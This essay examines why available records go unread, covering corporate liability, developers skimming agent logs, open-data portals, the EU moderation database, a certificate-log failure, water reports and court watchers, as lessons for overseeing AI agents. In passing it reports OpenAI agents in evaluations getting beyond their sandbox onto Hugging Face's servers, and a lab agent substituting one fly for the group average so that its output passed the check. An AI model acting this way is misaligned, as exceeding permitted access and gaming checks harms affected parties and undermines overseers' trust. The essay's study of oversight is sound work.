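A company might also prefer not to know about its employees' crimes. Jennifer Arlen, a law professor, explained why in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). When the law holds a company responsible for those crimes, monitoring employees deters some crimes because employees expect to get caught. It also makes the authorities more likely to learn about the crimes that still happen. If the second effect is larger, the company can expect to pay more in penalties if it monitors, and a higher penalty can lead it to monitor less.

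To see how this could work with agents, suppose a company's agents commit 10 breaches a year, and the regulator discovers one and fines the company $100,000 for it. The company then starts reading its agents' transcripts and fixing what it finds, and breaches fall to six. But its staff now write reports about the breaches they discover, and the regulator learns of three from these reports. The company's fines rise to $300,000, even though it prevented four breaches. Doubling the fine per breach would make things worse, because monitoring would then add $400,000 to the company's fines instead of $200,000.

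The usual reply is to reduce the penalty for companies that find and report their own breaches. In this example, the fine on the three breaches would have to fall by two-thirds, to about $33,000 each, for the company to break even, and further to cover the cost of the reading. To keep such a large discount from letting companies off lightly, Arlen and Reinier Kraakman proposed in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) keeping the full penalty high and reserving the reduction for companies that monitor, report and cooperate. Both penalties can be fairly severe, because it is the difference between them that encourages a company to look. US federal sentencing guidelines have followed a version of this approach since 1991, with lower fines for organisations that have effective compliance programmes or report their offences promptly.

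The reply is less complete for AI agents, for two reasons. First, Arlen's employees behave better because they fear getting caught, but the prospect of getting caught may not affect an agent at all. If it doesn't, the fall from 10 breaches to six depends entirely on people fixing what they find. Second, a regulator's discount binds only the regulator. A customer who sues over leaked data may be able to use the company's own findings as evidence, however leniently the regulator treated the company.

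The EU's AI Act gives deployers a reason not to read their logs, because a deployer that never opens them is less likely to find a risk it would have to report. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, deployers will have a separate duty to monitor those systems, and deliberately not looking would breach it. How well that duty works will depend on whether regulators can tell careful monitoring from a token effort.

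Individual users may face similar incentives. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, warns that users risk becoming "liability sponges", people who absorb the blame for failures that others caused. If an employer blames users no matter what they did, users still have a reason to read the log, because catching the error is their only protection. But if the employer is harsher on someone who opened the log and missed the error than on someone who never opened it, users have a reason not to read it.

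There is much less evidence that concerns about liability keep records unread than there is for free riding or for missing rare targets. Arlen's paper presents a theoretical model, and data would be hard to collect, since a company that avoids looking at its records is unlikely to write down why. Nothing public suggests that legal caution was why OpenAI had no monitor on the July evaluations.

### Agents leave little time or reason to look

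People give work to agents to save time, and reading everything an agent did can use up much of the time saved. Passi and Singh describe an experiment in which researchers asked a team of five agents which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to produce the names of two cities, and the log ran to 7,230 words. Checking the answer by reading the log would take half an hour at an ordinary reading speed.

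Few people read the records of what their agents do. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025. The developers put effort into instructing their agents, planning with them and reviewing the finished code. They rarely watched the agents at work, and most never deliberately read the agents' reasoning. One said of an agent's intermediate steps, "I don't care what it does in between."

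When these developers reviewed the results, they relied on four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a fair account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output and summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line and thought the code "looked legit". Reading it protected him very little, because he could not have recognised many of the possible mistakes.

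Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did Dhanorkar and colleagues. Most were at well-resourced technology companies, and all used agents for work at least once a week. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect other users to find oversight harder, which seems likely for people with less expertise. We cannot tell from 17 interviews how common these habits are.

Checking only the output can fail even when an expert does it. Passi and Singh spent time in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents handle ordinary research tasks. One task used video of fruit flies exposed to a light that switched on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average across the group. Instead it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group average, so the agent's figures fell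 within the allowed margin and its work passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached the result.

The same method could have given a badly wrong answer on other data, with no correct figure to compare it with. Checking only outputs is easiest when the correct answer is known, and even then it missed the agent's mistake.

The laboratory also had a check that takes seconds, much less time than reading a full log. In a task about how flies walk, the lead researcher plotted the positions of a left and a right leg. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls, and if they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. Somebody had to know enough about flies to think of this check, and it can still miss errors. If the agent moves data between two programming languages, where one counts from zero and the other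 from one, every label can shift by a single video frame while the plot still looks fine.

A more pessimistic argument is that people get worse at supervising agents the more they use them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe several ways this could happen. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. Agents also produce material faster than anyone can follow. Over time, users who no longer do the work themselves lose the skills they would need to spot a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues trace this last point to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that automation leaves operators least practised when they have to step in. The three researchers add that careless approvals could also make the next version of an agent worse, if developers train it on human feedback.

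*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation, from chatbots, and from users' descriptions of their own habits. Samir Passi co-wrote all three of these works on agents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be.

The share of requests that users approve doesn't show how attentive they are. If 98 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user refuses the two harmful ones and approves 98, while a user who clicks "yes" without looking approves all 100. A better test would be to plant some harmful requests and count how many of them users refuse.

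### When it makes sense not to read

Many people who leave records unread are making a reasonable choice. Dhanorkar and colleagues think the developers seldom watched their agents mainly because the tasks they assigned were small and simple, finished quickly, and were easy to check afterwards. If a mistake in a prototype takes five minutes to undo, spending half an hour looking for it is a waste.

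The value of reading a record is the chance that it contains an error, times the chance that the reader catches the error in time, times the loss this prevents. The hypothetical figures below assume that a reader catches 70% of errors and that reading takes $10 worth of time.

| Task | Chance of an error | Loss if nobody catches it | Value of reading | Worth $10? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
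| A small code change that is easy to reverse | 2% | $200 | $2.80 | No |
| An email containing customer data | 0.5% | $20,000 | $70 | Yes |
| A code change that the agent copies into 1,000 places | 2% | $200,000 | $2,800 | Yes |

The email is less likely to contain an error than the small code change, but reading it matters more because nobody can unsend it. The developers interviewed seem to have reasoned roughly this way. One was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype, while another, whose code had to fit into a larger system, approved every line.

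The objection is therefore right about many individual records, probably most of them, but it gives much less support to the idea that nobody needs to read any. In the last row of the table, for example, each copy of the change is small and easy to reverse, so someone looking at one copy could sensibly skip it. But the same error in 1,000 places is a large problem, and reading a single copy would probably reveal it.

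People also have to estimate, before they read, how likely a problem is and how much harm it could do, and they can be badly wrong about both. If OpenAI's staff left the July transcripts unread because they trusted the sandbox, their decision was sensible but based on a false belief about how much damage the agents could do, and the transcripts were the best evidence against that belief. Tasks also change. The interviews date from the summer of 2025, and Dhanorkar and colleagues warn that monitoring that is optional for small tasks may be necessary for longer and more complex ones.

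The table also includes the whole loss, no matter who suffers it. Suppose the misdirected email does $20,000 of damage, but the company that sent it bears only $2,000 and the customer whose data leaked bears the rest. Reading the record is then worth $7 to the company, less than the $10 it costs. If the company leaves the record unread, it saves $3 and the customer loses protection worth $63.

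## Do open-data portals produce scrutiny?

If a company has too little reason to read the records it holds, an obvious remedy is to publish them so that others can. Governments have been trying this since around 2009 with open-data portals, websites where public agencies post datasets that anyone can download and use for free. A portal may hold school test scores, budgets, contracts and crime figures. New York passed the first city open-data law in 2012, and President Obama ordered US federal agencies to put their data online a year later. Supporters also expected businesses and researchers to benefit, but a central aim was to let outsiders monitor governments.

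### The armchair auditors

In 2010 Eric Pickles, the British minister for local government, announced that he was abolishing the Audit Commission, the watchdog for council spending, and wanted an "army of armchair auditors" to do its work. Councils would publish every payment above £500, and residents would look through them for waste. When Public Finance's *You and whose army?* appeared, there was at least one such auditor, Adrian Short, who had built a website for exploring the payments of the Royal Borough of Windsor and Maidenhead.

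The political scientist Ben Worthy used a survey, interviews and freedom-of-information requests to find out who was looking at councils' spending data. His paper *Open data at the local level* (2015) reports that few people were. They were mostly businesses seeking contract details, campaign groups, a few journalists and some curious citizens, and their interest came in unpredictable bursts. Worthy thinks that most people lack the time, skills or interest to use the data, and that raw payments are hard to understand without context. In his 2013 survey, 60% of councils rated use of the data as low or very low, according to Democratic Audit's *Unless we change the way we think about transparency* (2015).

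Councils may have had reasons to play down the demand, since some suspected that ministers wanted the data to make councils look wasteful. But Worthy and Waugh (2024), in *More open, more democratic or better at hiding?*, reviewed two decades of research and also found that the spending data was very little used. Some of its users were the councils' own officials and councillors.

Some of the British public does take an interest in what councils do. Freedom-of-information law lets anyone ask a public body for a particular record, and requests to local government rose from 60,000 in 2005 to an estimated 467,000 in 2017. In two polls, between 10% and 15% of people said they had made a request to some public body. Many local requests concern allotments, parking or the state of the roads. One request led to the discovery that Liverpool councillors had had parking fines cancelled, and two of them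 stepped down.

People who file a records request already have a question, as does a customer who complains about a misdirected email. But people who visit a portal see records of thousands of payments and have no particular reason to suspect any of them.

### What people download

Low use is common outside Britain too. In *Open government data*, Quarati (2021) collected view and download counts from December 2019 for about 400,000 datasets on 28 portals: eight national, four international and 16 run by US cities. Most of the datasets got little use. The US federal portal supplied about two-thirds of them, so the pooled figures depend heavily on that one site, but Quarati found the same pattern whatever a portal's size, software or territory. A smaller overview by De Martino (2019) at the same Italian institute, *Open Government Data usage*, had already found very light use and noted that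 portals rarely show visitors how much use they get.

If people ignore the data because they cannot find or understand it, datasets with better metadata (the description of what a dataset contains, who made it and when) should attract more use. Quarati scored the metadata on 17 measures and found no clear evidence of this, but Bright, Lee and colleagues (2019) found that people were more likely to download datasets with good metadata and regular updates. The better upkeep may not have caused those downloads, because agencies probably take more care of data that people already use.

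They also found that people downloaded data they could use to make a profit far more than data that could make government more transparent or improve its services. The free-rider argument predicts this, since a firm keeps what it earns from the data, while a resident who finds a wasteful contract shares the saving with the whole city.

For *Whose open data is it anyway?*, a study of New York's portal, the author gathered the descriptions of 2,605 datasets, judged which groups would find each one relevant, and compared views and downloads. Datasets judged relevant to citizens averaged 4,667 views, while the average was 10,685 for those judged relevant to private companies and 12,960 for those judged relevant to researchers. The categories overlap, and the author had little research to draw on in deciding what citizens find relevant.

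The averages also depend on a few very popular datasets. A single dataset supplied about 60% of views in the researchers' category. Without the most-viewed dataset in each category, the averages are roughly 5,200 views for researchers, 4,100 for citizens and 8,400 for companies. Commercially relevant data keeps its lead, but most of the researchers' lead disappears.

An armchair auditor would probably start with the 100 datasets on contracts and procurement. These averaged 722 views, compared with 6,628 for datasets on crime and public safety. Views are counted from when each dataset went online, and a view can be one person opening the page for a few seconds.

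### What a download measures

These studies all count visits or downloads, neither of which is the same as scrutiny. The counts can also be misleading. In January 2017, Jonathan Stoneman wrote in Computer Weekly that nobody had ever downloaded 31% of the datasets (11,481) on Data.gov.uk, the British government's portal. Boswarva (2017), in *UK open data*, checked the same statistics and found that the total included thousands of entries that were unpublished, defunct or not under an open licence. About 3,600 open datasets had no downloads, and most of those had been on the site for less than a year.

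Stoneman also reported two million downloads for 2016, but that was the total since December 2012. The figure for 2016 was slightly over 500,000. A "download" in these statistics meant only that someone had clicked a link, which might lead to another web page. The counts also leave out people who get the data from departments' own sites, where many departments publish it too.

Stoneman, a supporter of open data, was the sort of reader that portals are meant to attract. He looked up the published figures but drew the wrong conclusions because he misunderstood how the site compiled them. Boswarva knew enough to notice the mistake. Readers needed knowledge that was not on the page to interpret the statistics correctly, even though anyone could open them.

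Low counts can also hide useful reading. Worthy points out that users are not equal, since one journalist can have thousands of readers. If 1,000 people glance at a council's payments and one reporter finds a fraudulent contract in them, the portal records 1,001 visits even though only the reporter scrutinized the payments.

A better measure would be how many errors or abuses readers found and how many of those were corrected, but the usage studies did not measure either. They are good evidence that most datasets get little attention through their portals, and much weaker evidence of how much misconduct that attention uncovers.

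### Billions of moderation decisions

The European Commission's public database of content moderation decisions, which opened in September 2023, has had plenty of expert attention. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes or restricts something a user posted must send a statement of reasons to both the user and the database. These statements are closer to an agent's log than a council's payment records are. Each is a structured record of one decision, including the type of rule broken, the action taken and whether software made the decision.

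In early September 2026, the home page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Software made 43% of the decisions without human involvement. At ten seconds per statement, one person could read 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so keeping up would take more than 7,000 people. Many of the statements are routine, though. Maynard notes in *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly* that Google Shopping alone files hundreds of millions of product removals a month.

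Access to the DSA Transparency Database is fairly good. The European Commission offers a dashboard that needs little technical skill, and a search page covers the last six months. According to the documentation for its *DSA Transparency database tools*, older statements are available only in bulk files, which took up 4.1 terabytes by October 2024. So the people who have studied the database in depth are mostly academics who can write code.

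Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the first 100 days of the database, and compared them with the platforms' own published reports. A remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, with the most inconsistencies in X's. Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, later examined 1.58 billion statements from the months around the 2024 European election.

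*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) repeated the comparison on 630 million statements from the second half of 2025. The table shows how many times five of the platforms acted on their own initiative against posts that broke their terms. The two columns should roughly match.

| Platform | Actions in its own report | Actions in the EU database |
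| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| YouTube (excluding adverts) | 30.0 million | 0.17 million |
| X | 20.9 million | None |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 0.15 million |

X also oddly labelled almost all of its statements as concerning synthetic media. It recorded nearly every decision as made without automation on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. YouTube's report gave 47 million monthly users for the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people.

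This is real scrutiny. The researchers checked records against the law's requirements, recognised breaches and published them. It has also had some effect, since the Commission introduced common reporting templates in response to problems that earlier studies had found. But X had filed statements only about illegal content since the database opened. The first audit had identified this, and X was still doing it two years later. Researchers can publish a breach, but only the Commission can make a platform correct it. (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci also overlap as authors of several of these studies, so the group of close readers is smaller than the list of papers suggests.)

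The researchers' audits check whether a platform's figures are complete and consistent. They provide little evidence about whether the platform was right to remove a given post, because the database leaves out the post to protect users' privacy. A reader might learn that software removed a video on 3 March for breaking the platform's terms, but have no way to tell whether the video was a scam or a joke.

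The stated reasons are often too vague to help. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, Van De Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 99.8% of statements cite the platform's own terms rather than a law. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) attributes part of the problem to the form, which requires platforms to choose one of 17 categories, including a catch-all for other breaches of their terms. The catch-all's official subheadings include nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with more specific categories. Any breach of a specific rule is also a breach of the terms, so a platform can often pick the vaguer label without saying anything false.

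*Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of 439 million statements, concludes that the database is a useful new tool for researchers and civil society despite its shortcomings. The audits support this for checking whether platforms report properly. For individual decisions, a different part of the same law seems to work better. It lets users, who know what they posted and have a reason to object, take a dispute to an independent body. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases in one period and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those resolved. People probably contest the decisions that look most clearly wrong, so the overall error rate could be far below 52%.

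### Twelve certificates that nobody noticed

A public log can fail even when it includes the necessary content. In 2025 a breach went unnoticed even though the log contained everything needed to recognise it, and software could have found the breach.

A website proves its identity to a browser with a digital certificate, which is issued by a company called a certificate authority. Each browser or operating system trusts a list of these authorities, so one that issues a certificate to the wrong party could help an attacker impersonate a site. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which authorities record the certificates they issue. The logs don't prevent bad certificates, but a domain's owner can search them for any certificate it did not request.

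The internet company Cloudflare runs a widely used service at 1.1.1.1 that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how a Croatian authority, Fina, issued 12 certificates for that address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said they were for internal testing. It had revoked nine by July 2025, some within minutes, but three were still valid when someone raised the matter on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. By then, the first certificate had been public for more than 18 months.

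Cloudflare was as well placed to notice as almost anyone, because it operates some of these public logs and sells a service that includes alerts about unexpected certificates. It writes that it failed three times. First, its alert system did not cover certificates for numerical addresses. Second, it had not built good enough filters, and it had too many names and certificates for staff to review by hand. Third, because the alerts were so noisy, it had not turned them on for all of its own domains.

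Outsiders then had trouble getting Cloudflare to act. Cloudflare misjudged two reports sent through its security reporting channel on 2 and 3 September. It acted only after a third appeared on a public mailing list later on 3 September, declaring an incident 69 minutes after that message. Fina had revoked the remaining certificates by the next morning.

Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, and an attack would also have required intercepting users' traffic. Publication did help in the end, because strangers found the problem in a public log. That took some luck, because Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs. Browsers generally refuse certificates that are not logged, but most of the software that uses 1.1.1.1 does not check.

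The standard was also very simple. Any certificate for 1.1.1.1 that Cloudflare had not requested was a breach, and a short program could have checked for one every hour. Very few of the rules that apply to an AI agent are this simple or this easy to check.

### Water reports that come by post

Perhaps the trouble is that people have to go and look for the information. US drinking-water suppliers give it to their customers directly. A 1996 law requires them to produce an annual report listing any violations of water standards, and suppliers with at least 10,000 customers had to mail it to every household. In a 2008 study of Massachusetts suppliers, Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead compared the change in violations at those that had to mail the report with the change at smaller ones that did not. They estimated that mailing the report cut violations by 30% to 44%.

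The later national study, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023), points to an explanation other than people reading the reports delivered to them and then putting pressure on suppliers. It covers 46,900 suppliers from 1990 to 2001 and relies on rules that varied with supplier size. Suppliers with up to 500 customers only had to provide the report on request, those with 501 to 9,999 had to publish it, for instance in a local newspaper, and larger ones had to mail it. The very largest also had to put it online.

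Baker and colleagues matched suppliers just above or well above the threshold for a stricter rule with similar suppliers below it. They then compared how the groups' violations changed after 1998, the first reporting year. Having to publish reduced health-related violations by 0.039 per supplier per year, from an average of 0.119, or about a third. Mailing had no clear additional effect; one version of the analysis found a small benefit, but the main version did not.

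The reduction was also about the same whatever the customers' income, education or politics. Baker and colleagues therefore think pressure from customers is an unlikely cause. They think operators most likely learned from having to report and improved how they worked, but they had no data on what operators did, so they could not test this directly. Their explanation would fit with how hard the reports are to follow. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *Poor accessibility of water utilities’ consumer confidence reports* describes an analysis of 268 reports, which found that they communicated risk poorly.

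The fall of a third is uncertain, because Baker and colleagues could no longer detect an effect when they excluded suppliers with more than 10,000 customers and used their fuller adjustment for size. Earlier research had also found that some suppliers timed or chose their water samples strategically to avoid detecting violations, and the national data could not show whether the new reports encouraged more of this. Some of the recorded improvement might therefore reflect changes in sampling rather than cleaner water.

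### What publishing agents' logs would do

The water result suggests that a duty to disclose can improve the discloser, but it does not clearly support publishing agents' raw logs if nobody reads them. Before a supplier can print a water report, somebody has to test the water and compare the results with the legal limits. A company can set its software to upload every log its agents produce without any employee reading a line. A closer equivalent to the water report would be a duty to publish how many breaches the company found in its agents' logs that year.

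That duty would need to be paired with a duty to read logs, since a company that reads none will find no breaches. US law requires drinking-water suppliers to take samples at set times and treats a missed sample as itself a violation. A similar rule for agents could set how many logs a company must read and how it selects them, and require it to publish the number read and the selection method alongside the number of breaches.

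Publishing the full log of the misdirected email would repeat the leak on a larger scale, because the log contains the customer's data. If the company removes the recipient and the text, the public entry shows only that an agent sent an email at 10:14 and that the call succeeded, so readers have almost no way to tell whether the email was a breach. The EU's moderation database already has this problem, and agents' logs are likely to contain more private material than moderation decisions do.

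Publication looks most promising where a particular outsider can recognise a breach from a few harmless details, as Cloudflare could have done. For example, companies might publish a searchable list of the outside systems their agents had logged in to. Hugging Face knew that it had not invited OpenAI's agents onto its servers, so an entry with its name would have been enough to alert it to the breach. Such a list would include only logins that the software recorded, and agents that steal credentials may also avoid the recorded route. The systems' owners would also need working alerts, which Cloudflare lacked for its own address.

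For most other breaches, British experience suggests that letting people request records works better than publishing everything. A customer who suspects that an agent mishandled their data could ask for the log entries that concern them, and the company could check who was asking before it released anything private. This would not help with harms that nobody suspects. Companies would also have to tell customers when an agent had acted on their account, so that customers knew there was a log to ask for.

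## What do volunteer court watchers achieve?

Court watchers are volunteers who sit in on hearings, write down what happens and report it. Most people ignore these hearings, though anyone can attend. In the United States, groups such as Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) have watched drink-driving cases since the 1980s. Many newer groups watch bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a person facing charges will wait for trial at home or in jail.

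Many volunteer court watchers have an unusually large personal stake in the work, which may explain why they don't leave it to others, even though it takes unpaid hours and mostly benefits strangers. *Assessment of Citizen Group Court Monitoring Programs* (Probst, Lewis and colleagues, 1987) cites a survey in which nearly half the presidents of MADD chapters had lost a relative in a drink-driving crash. Other watchers have been in jail themselves or are campaigning to change the law.

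Volunteer court watchers might learn things that official data leave out, and their presence might change how judges behave. The evidence for the first is considerably stronger.

### How a programme works

The Maryland Office of the Public Defender's *Bail Reviewed* (2018) describes a fairly typical project. The office, which represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer, recruited 64 volunteers through religious congregations, advocacy groups and law schools. Its staff trained them for two hours on bail hearings and on the form they would fill in for each one.

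Hearings moved too fast for volunteers to complete the whole form, so the office told them to prioritize four things: the defendant's name or case number, each side's recommendation, the charges, and the judge's decision. It discarded any hearing missing one of these and pooled the other 1,652.

The case number is especially useful because it lets a group look up missing details later. Baltimore Beat's *Baltimore Courtwatch* describes volunteers who listen to hearings by phone and take notes by hand, because recording is illegal in Maryland. They then look up each case in the courts' online database and enter everything in a form that feeds a spreadsheet. Groups use the results to publish reports, write to officials or embarrass them on social media.

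### Why an open courtroom needs watchers

A member of the public can attend a bail hearing and still learn very little. In Chicago in August 2017, court watchers saw judges decide cases in under 30 seconds, over the noise of air conditioners and a printer. New York's hearings are full of case numbers and legal shorthand, and police officers blocked one watcher's view there, according to The Appeal's *The Court Watch Movement Wants To Expose The ‘House of Cards’*.

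Hearings are also hard to study afterwards. The Appeal notes that Illinois courts are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Where a court records its hearings, someone still has to obtain the recordings and go through them one at a time. A table of outcomes is easier to use, but it may show only that a judge set bail at $5,000, not whether anyone asked if the defendant could pay it.

Watchers also notice things that would never appear in such a table. Defendants in Maryland often attend by video from jail. During one hearing, the screen facing the judge failed, so the judge had to ask a volunteer what the defendant looked like, and the volunteer said the woman was crying.

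### What watchers learned in Chicago

In July 2017, the chief judge of Cook County, which includes Chicago, ordered judges to stop setting bail higher than defendants could afford. The order took effect for felony cases on 18 September. The Coalition to End Money Bond's *Monitoring Cook County's Central Bond Court* (2018) reports what volunteers saw in August and from 18 September to 22 October. More than 70 volunteers took part, but some of their notes were illegible, incomplete or duplicates, so the figures come from 46 volunteers. They cover 3,045 defendants, 1,696 before the order took effect and 1,349 after.

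The chief judge and the county sheriff's office produced counts of their own, which allow a check on the volunteers' accuracy.

| Who counted | Released without paying: before | After | Had to pay a deposit: before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watchers | 25% | 51% | 48% | 23% |
| Chief judge | 25% | 49% | 46% | 22% |
| Sheriff's office | 21% | 55% | 53% | 21% |

Volunteers with paper forms got roughly the same figures as the officials, though the two sets are not exactly comparable. The sheriff's "before" figures come from late 2016, and the Coalition to End Money Bond gives 43% instead of 48% in another part of its report.

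This agreement also means that the watchers' main figures added little to what officials already knew. Their main contribution was to record whether judges followed the part of the order about affordability. In August, the watchers recorded whether anyone asked about ability to pay in the cases of 1,085 defendants, and someone did for 79 of them, or 7%. After the order, the court heard what the defendant could afford in 225 of the 281 cases where a judge required money, or 80%. The two percentages cover different groups of cases, but the gap is much too large for that to explain it.

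In 96 of those 225 cases, the judge set bail higher than the defendant could pay, even after hearing the amount. One judge did so in 68 of 101 cases. He then read aloud the finding that the order required, including the statement that the defendant "has the present ability to pay". Someone who checked only whether judges had made the required finding would have concluded that he was following the order.

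Watchers were in court both before and after the improvement, so their arrival didn't cause it. The chief judge replaced every judge in the bond court on the day the order took effect, so it is impossible to tell from the figures how much of the improvement came from the new rule and how much from the new judges.

### What watchers learned in New York

New York State restricted money bail from 1 January 2020. Court Watch NYC set out to observe the first 100 days, and its *Same Game, Different Rules* gives figures for the first 70. Fifty-nine volunteers watched 937 arraignments (defendants' first appearances before a judge) over 120 three-hour shifts, and the group compared these with 778 it had seen in 2019.

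In the hearings the group watched, the share of defendants for whom judges set bail fell from 22% to 10%, while the share released with conditions, such as supervision, rose from 8% to 22%. The share released with no conditions stayed at about two-thirds, so supervision had largely replaced bail.

The watchers also noticed a loophole. Judges who set bail now had to offer at least three ways of paying it, including one meant to require little or no money up front, but they could set a higher amount for that option. In one case, a judge offered a choice of $25,000 in cash, a $25,000 bond from a commercial company, or a $100,000 bond with 10% down. The last option was meant to be easier, but it required $10,000 up front, while the company could legally charge at most $1,760. The defendant would get the $10,000 back only after attending every hearing. In 78% of the cases with bail, judges set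 the option meant to be easier at twice the cash amount or more.

Like the Chicago judge, these judges had done what the rule literally required, so a watcher had to know the rule's purpose to see the problem.

Some of the group's other findings are weaker. In more than 75% of cases, its volunteers did not hear the judge mention ability to pay, but some judges may have mentioned it unheard in courtrooms where much of the speech is inaudible.

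### Does being watched change what judges do?

Watchers often believe that their presence changes what judges do. The New Republic quotes a volunteer whom a public defender had thanked because "judges will set lower bail if you're in the room". In New Orleans, the head of another group told The Appeal about judges who were about to jail someone over a missed drug test, noticed the watchers, and instead gave the person a lawyer or another chance to take the test. Such stories are plausible, but people remember a hearing where the judge relented better than the many where nothing happened.

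None of these bail projects compared watched hearings with unwatched ones. The best comparison comes from drink-driving cases in Maine. Shinar (1990), in *Impact of Court Monitoring on DWI Adjudication*, examined all 9,137 such cases from 1987, including 397 in which a MADD volunteer had attended at least one session. Volunteers made themselves known to the judge and lawyers but did not speak during the case. Shinar compared conviction rates in three ways.

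| Comparison | Watched cases | Unwatched cases | Did outcomes differ significantly? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All courts in Maine | 92.4% | 87.4% | Yes |
| The same five courts | 92.0% | 89.4% | No |
| Similar drivers in other courts | 93.1% | 89.3% | Yes |

In the first comparison, prosecutors and judges dismissed 6% of watched cases and 11% of the rest. But about half of the gap in convictions disappears when cases are compared within the same courts, and the rest could be chance. The significance test in the matched comparison covered convictions, dismissals and acquittals together. The difference in convictions alone falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

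Shinar suggests that the same-court gap may be small because judges who see a watcher every week become stricter in all their cases. If so, unwatched cases in these courts should have ended in conviction more often than cases elsewhere. They did, by 89.4% to 87.1%, but this difference was not statistically significant either. The data are consistent with a modest effect that spreads to unwatched cases, but also with no effect in courts that happened to be slightly stricter.

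Shinar expected watchers to matter most where judges had the most discretion. He reports that 96% of drivers who refused an alcohol test were convicted when a watcher was present, against 78% when none was. This seems to be an error, because those percentages match the figures in another of the study's tables for drivers whose test results were *missing*. For drivers who refused the test, that table shows 94% with a watcher and 89% without.

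### Why a change need not come from the watchers

The Maine volunteers went to court when they were free, so the cases they watched were not a random sample. Shinar checked that watched and unwatched drivers were similar in age, sex, alcohol level and previous arrests, which makes the comparison more credible. But his definition of a watched case can also bias the comparison. A case that a prosecutor drops early has fewer sessions, so a volunteer has fewer chances to see it. Watched cases would therefore include fewer dismissals even if the watchers had no influence.

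Comparing a court before and after watchers arrive has a different weakness. Volunteers tend to organise when public anger about an issue is growing, and that anger can also produce new laws and stricter judges. Probst and colleagues had this problem when they compared two communities that had well-run programmes, each with a similar community that had none. In Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the average fine rose from $50 to $75 after the programme began. A new state law followed six months later, and the average reached $261, which was no longer significantly different from the comparison town's.

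Their results for Douglas County, Nebraska, were stronger. Before a new law took effect there, the share of male repeat offenders whom judges sent to jail rose from 20% to 37%. But the tougher treatment continued after MADD stopped watching. Perhaps the watchers had permanently changed local attitudes, or perhaps something else had caused the tougher treatment.

An earlier study in New York State found a lower conviction rate while volunteers were watching. The study is weak evidence in either direction because, as Shinar explains, watchers also attended during periods that were supposed to have none, and the law changed partway through.

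Court watchers seem more likely than not to have a small effect in drink-driving cases, but the evidence is also consistent with no effect. A modern group could run a better test quite cheaply by sending volunteers only on randomly chosen court days, then using the court's own records to compare outcomes on those days with outcomes on other days.

If visible watchers do influence judges, the judges may be leaning towards what they think the watchers want rather than towards following the law. MADD's volunteers wanted harsher treatment and reported getting it, while bail watchers want more people released and report that more are. This is worrying because a defendant is entitled to a judge who ignores the audience.

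An effect on judges would also make the watchers' data less reliable. Court Watch NYC's volunteers wear bright yellow shirts, and the group believes that judges are more lenient when they see the shirts and that its figures therefore understate how harsh the courts are. If so, the figures describe only hearings where volunteers were visible, and nobody knows how much other hearings differ.

### Few watchers, and no power to correct

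Watchers see a small part of what courts do. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, cites a count by Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) that 120 watchers monitored about 33,000 impaired-driving cases in 2021, a small fraction of that year's arrests. When Probst and colleagues surveyed 68 programmes in the 1980s, over half had five or fewer active volunteers, and a typical volunteer stayed for six months to a year. Only 26% of programmes tried to cover every drink-driving case in their area. Another 38% concentrated on serious cases, such as those with injuries or repeat offenders, so their records were a poor guide to ordinary cases.

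Programmes that depend on so few people are fragile. The researchers selected 110 groups for the survey but dropped 37 that they could not reach or that were no longer watching. One group explained, "The president had a baby this spring so no monitoring this year." Officials can also make the work harder. One group said that a judge whispered verdicts so that the watchers would not hear them.

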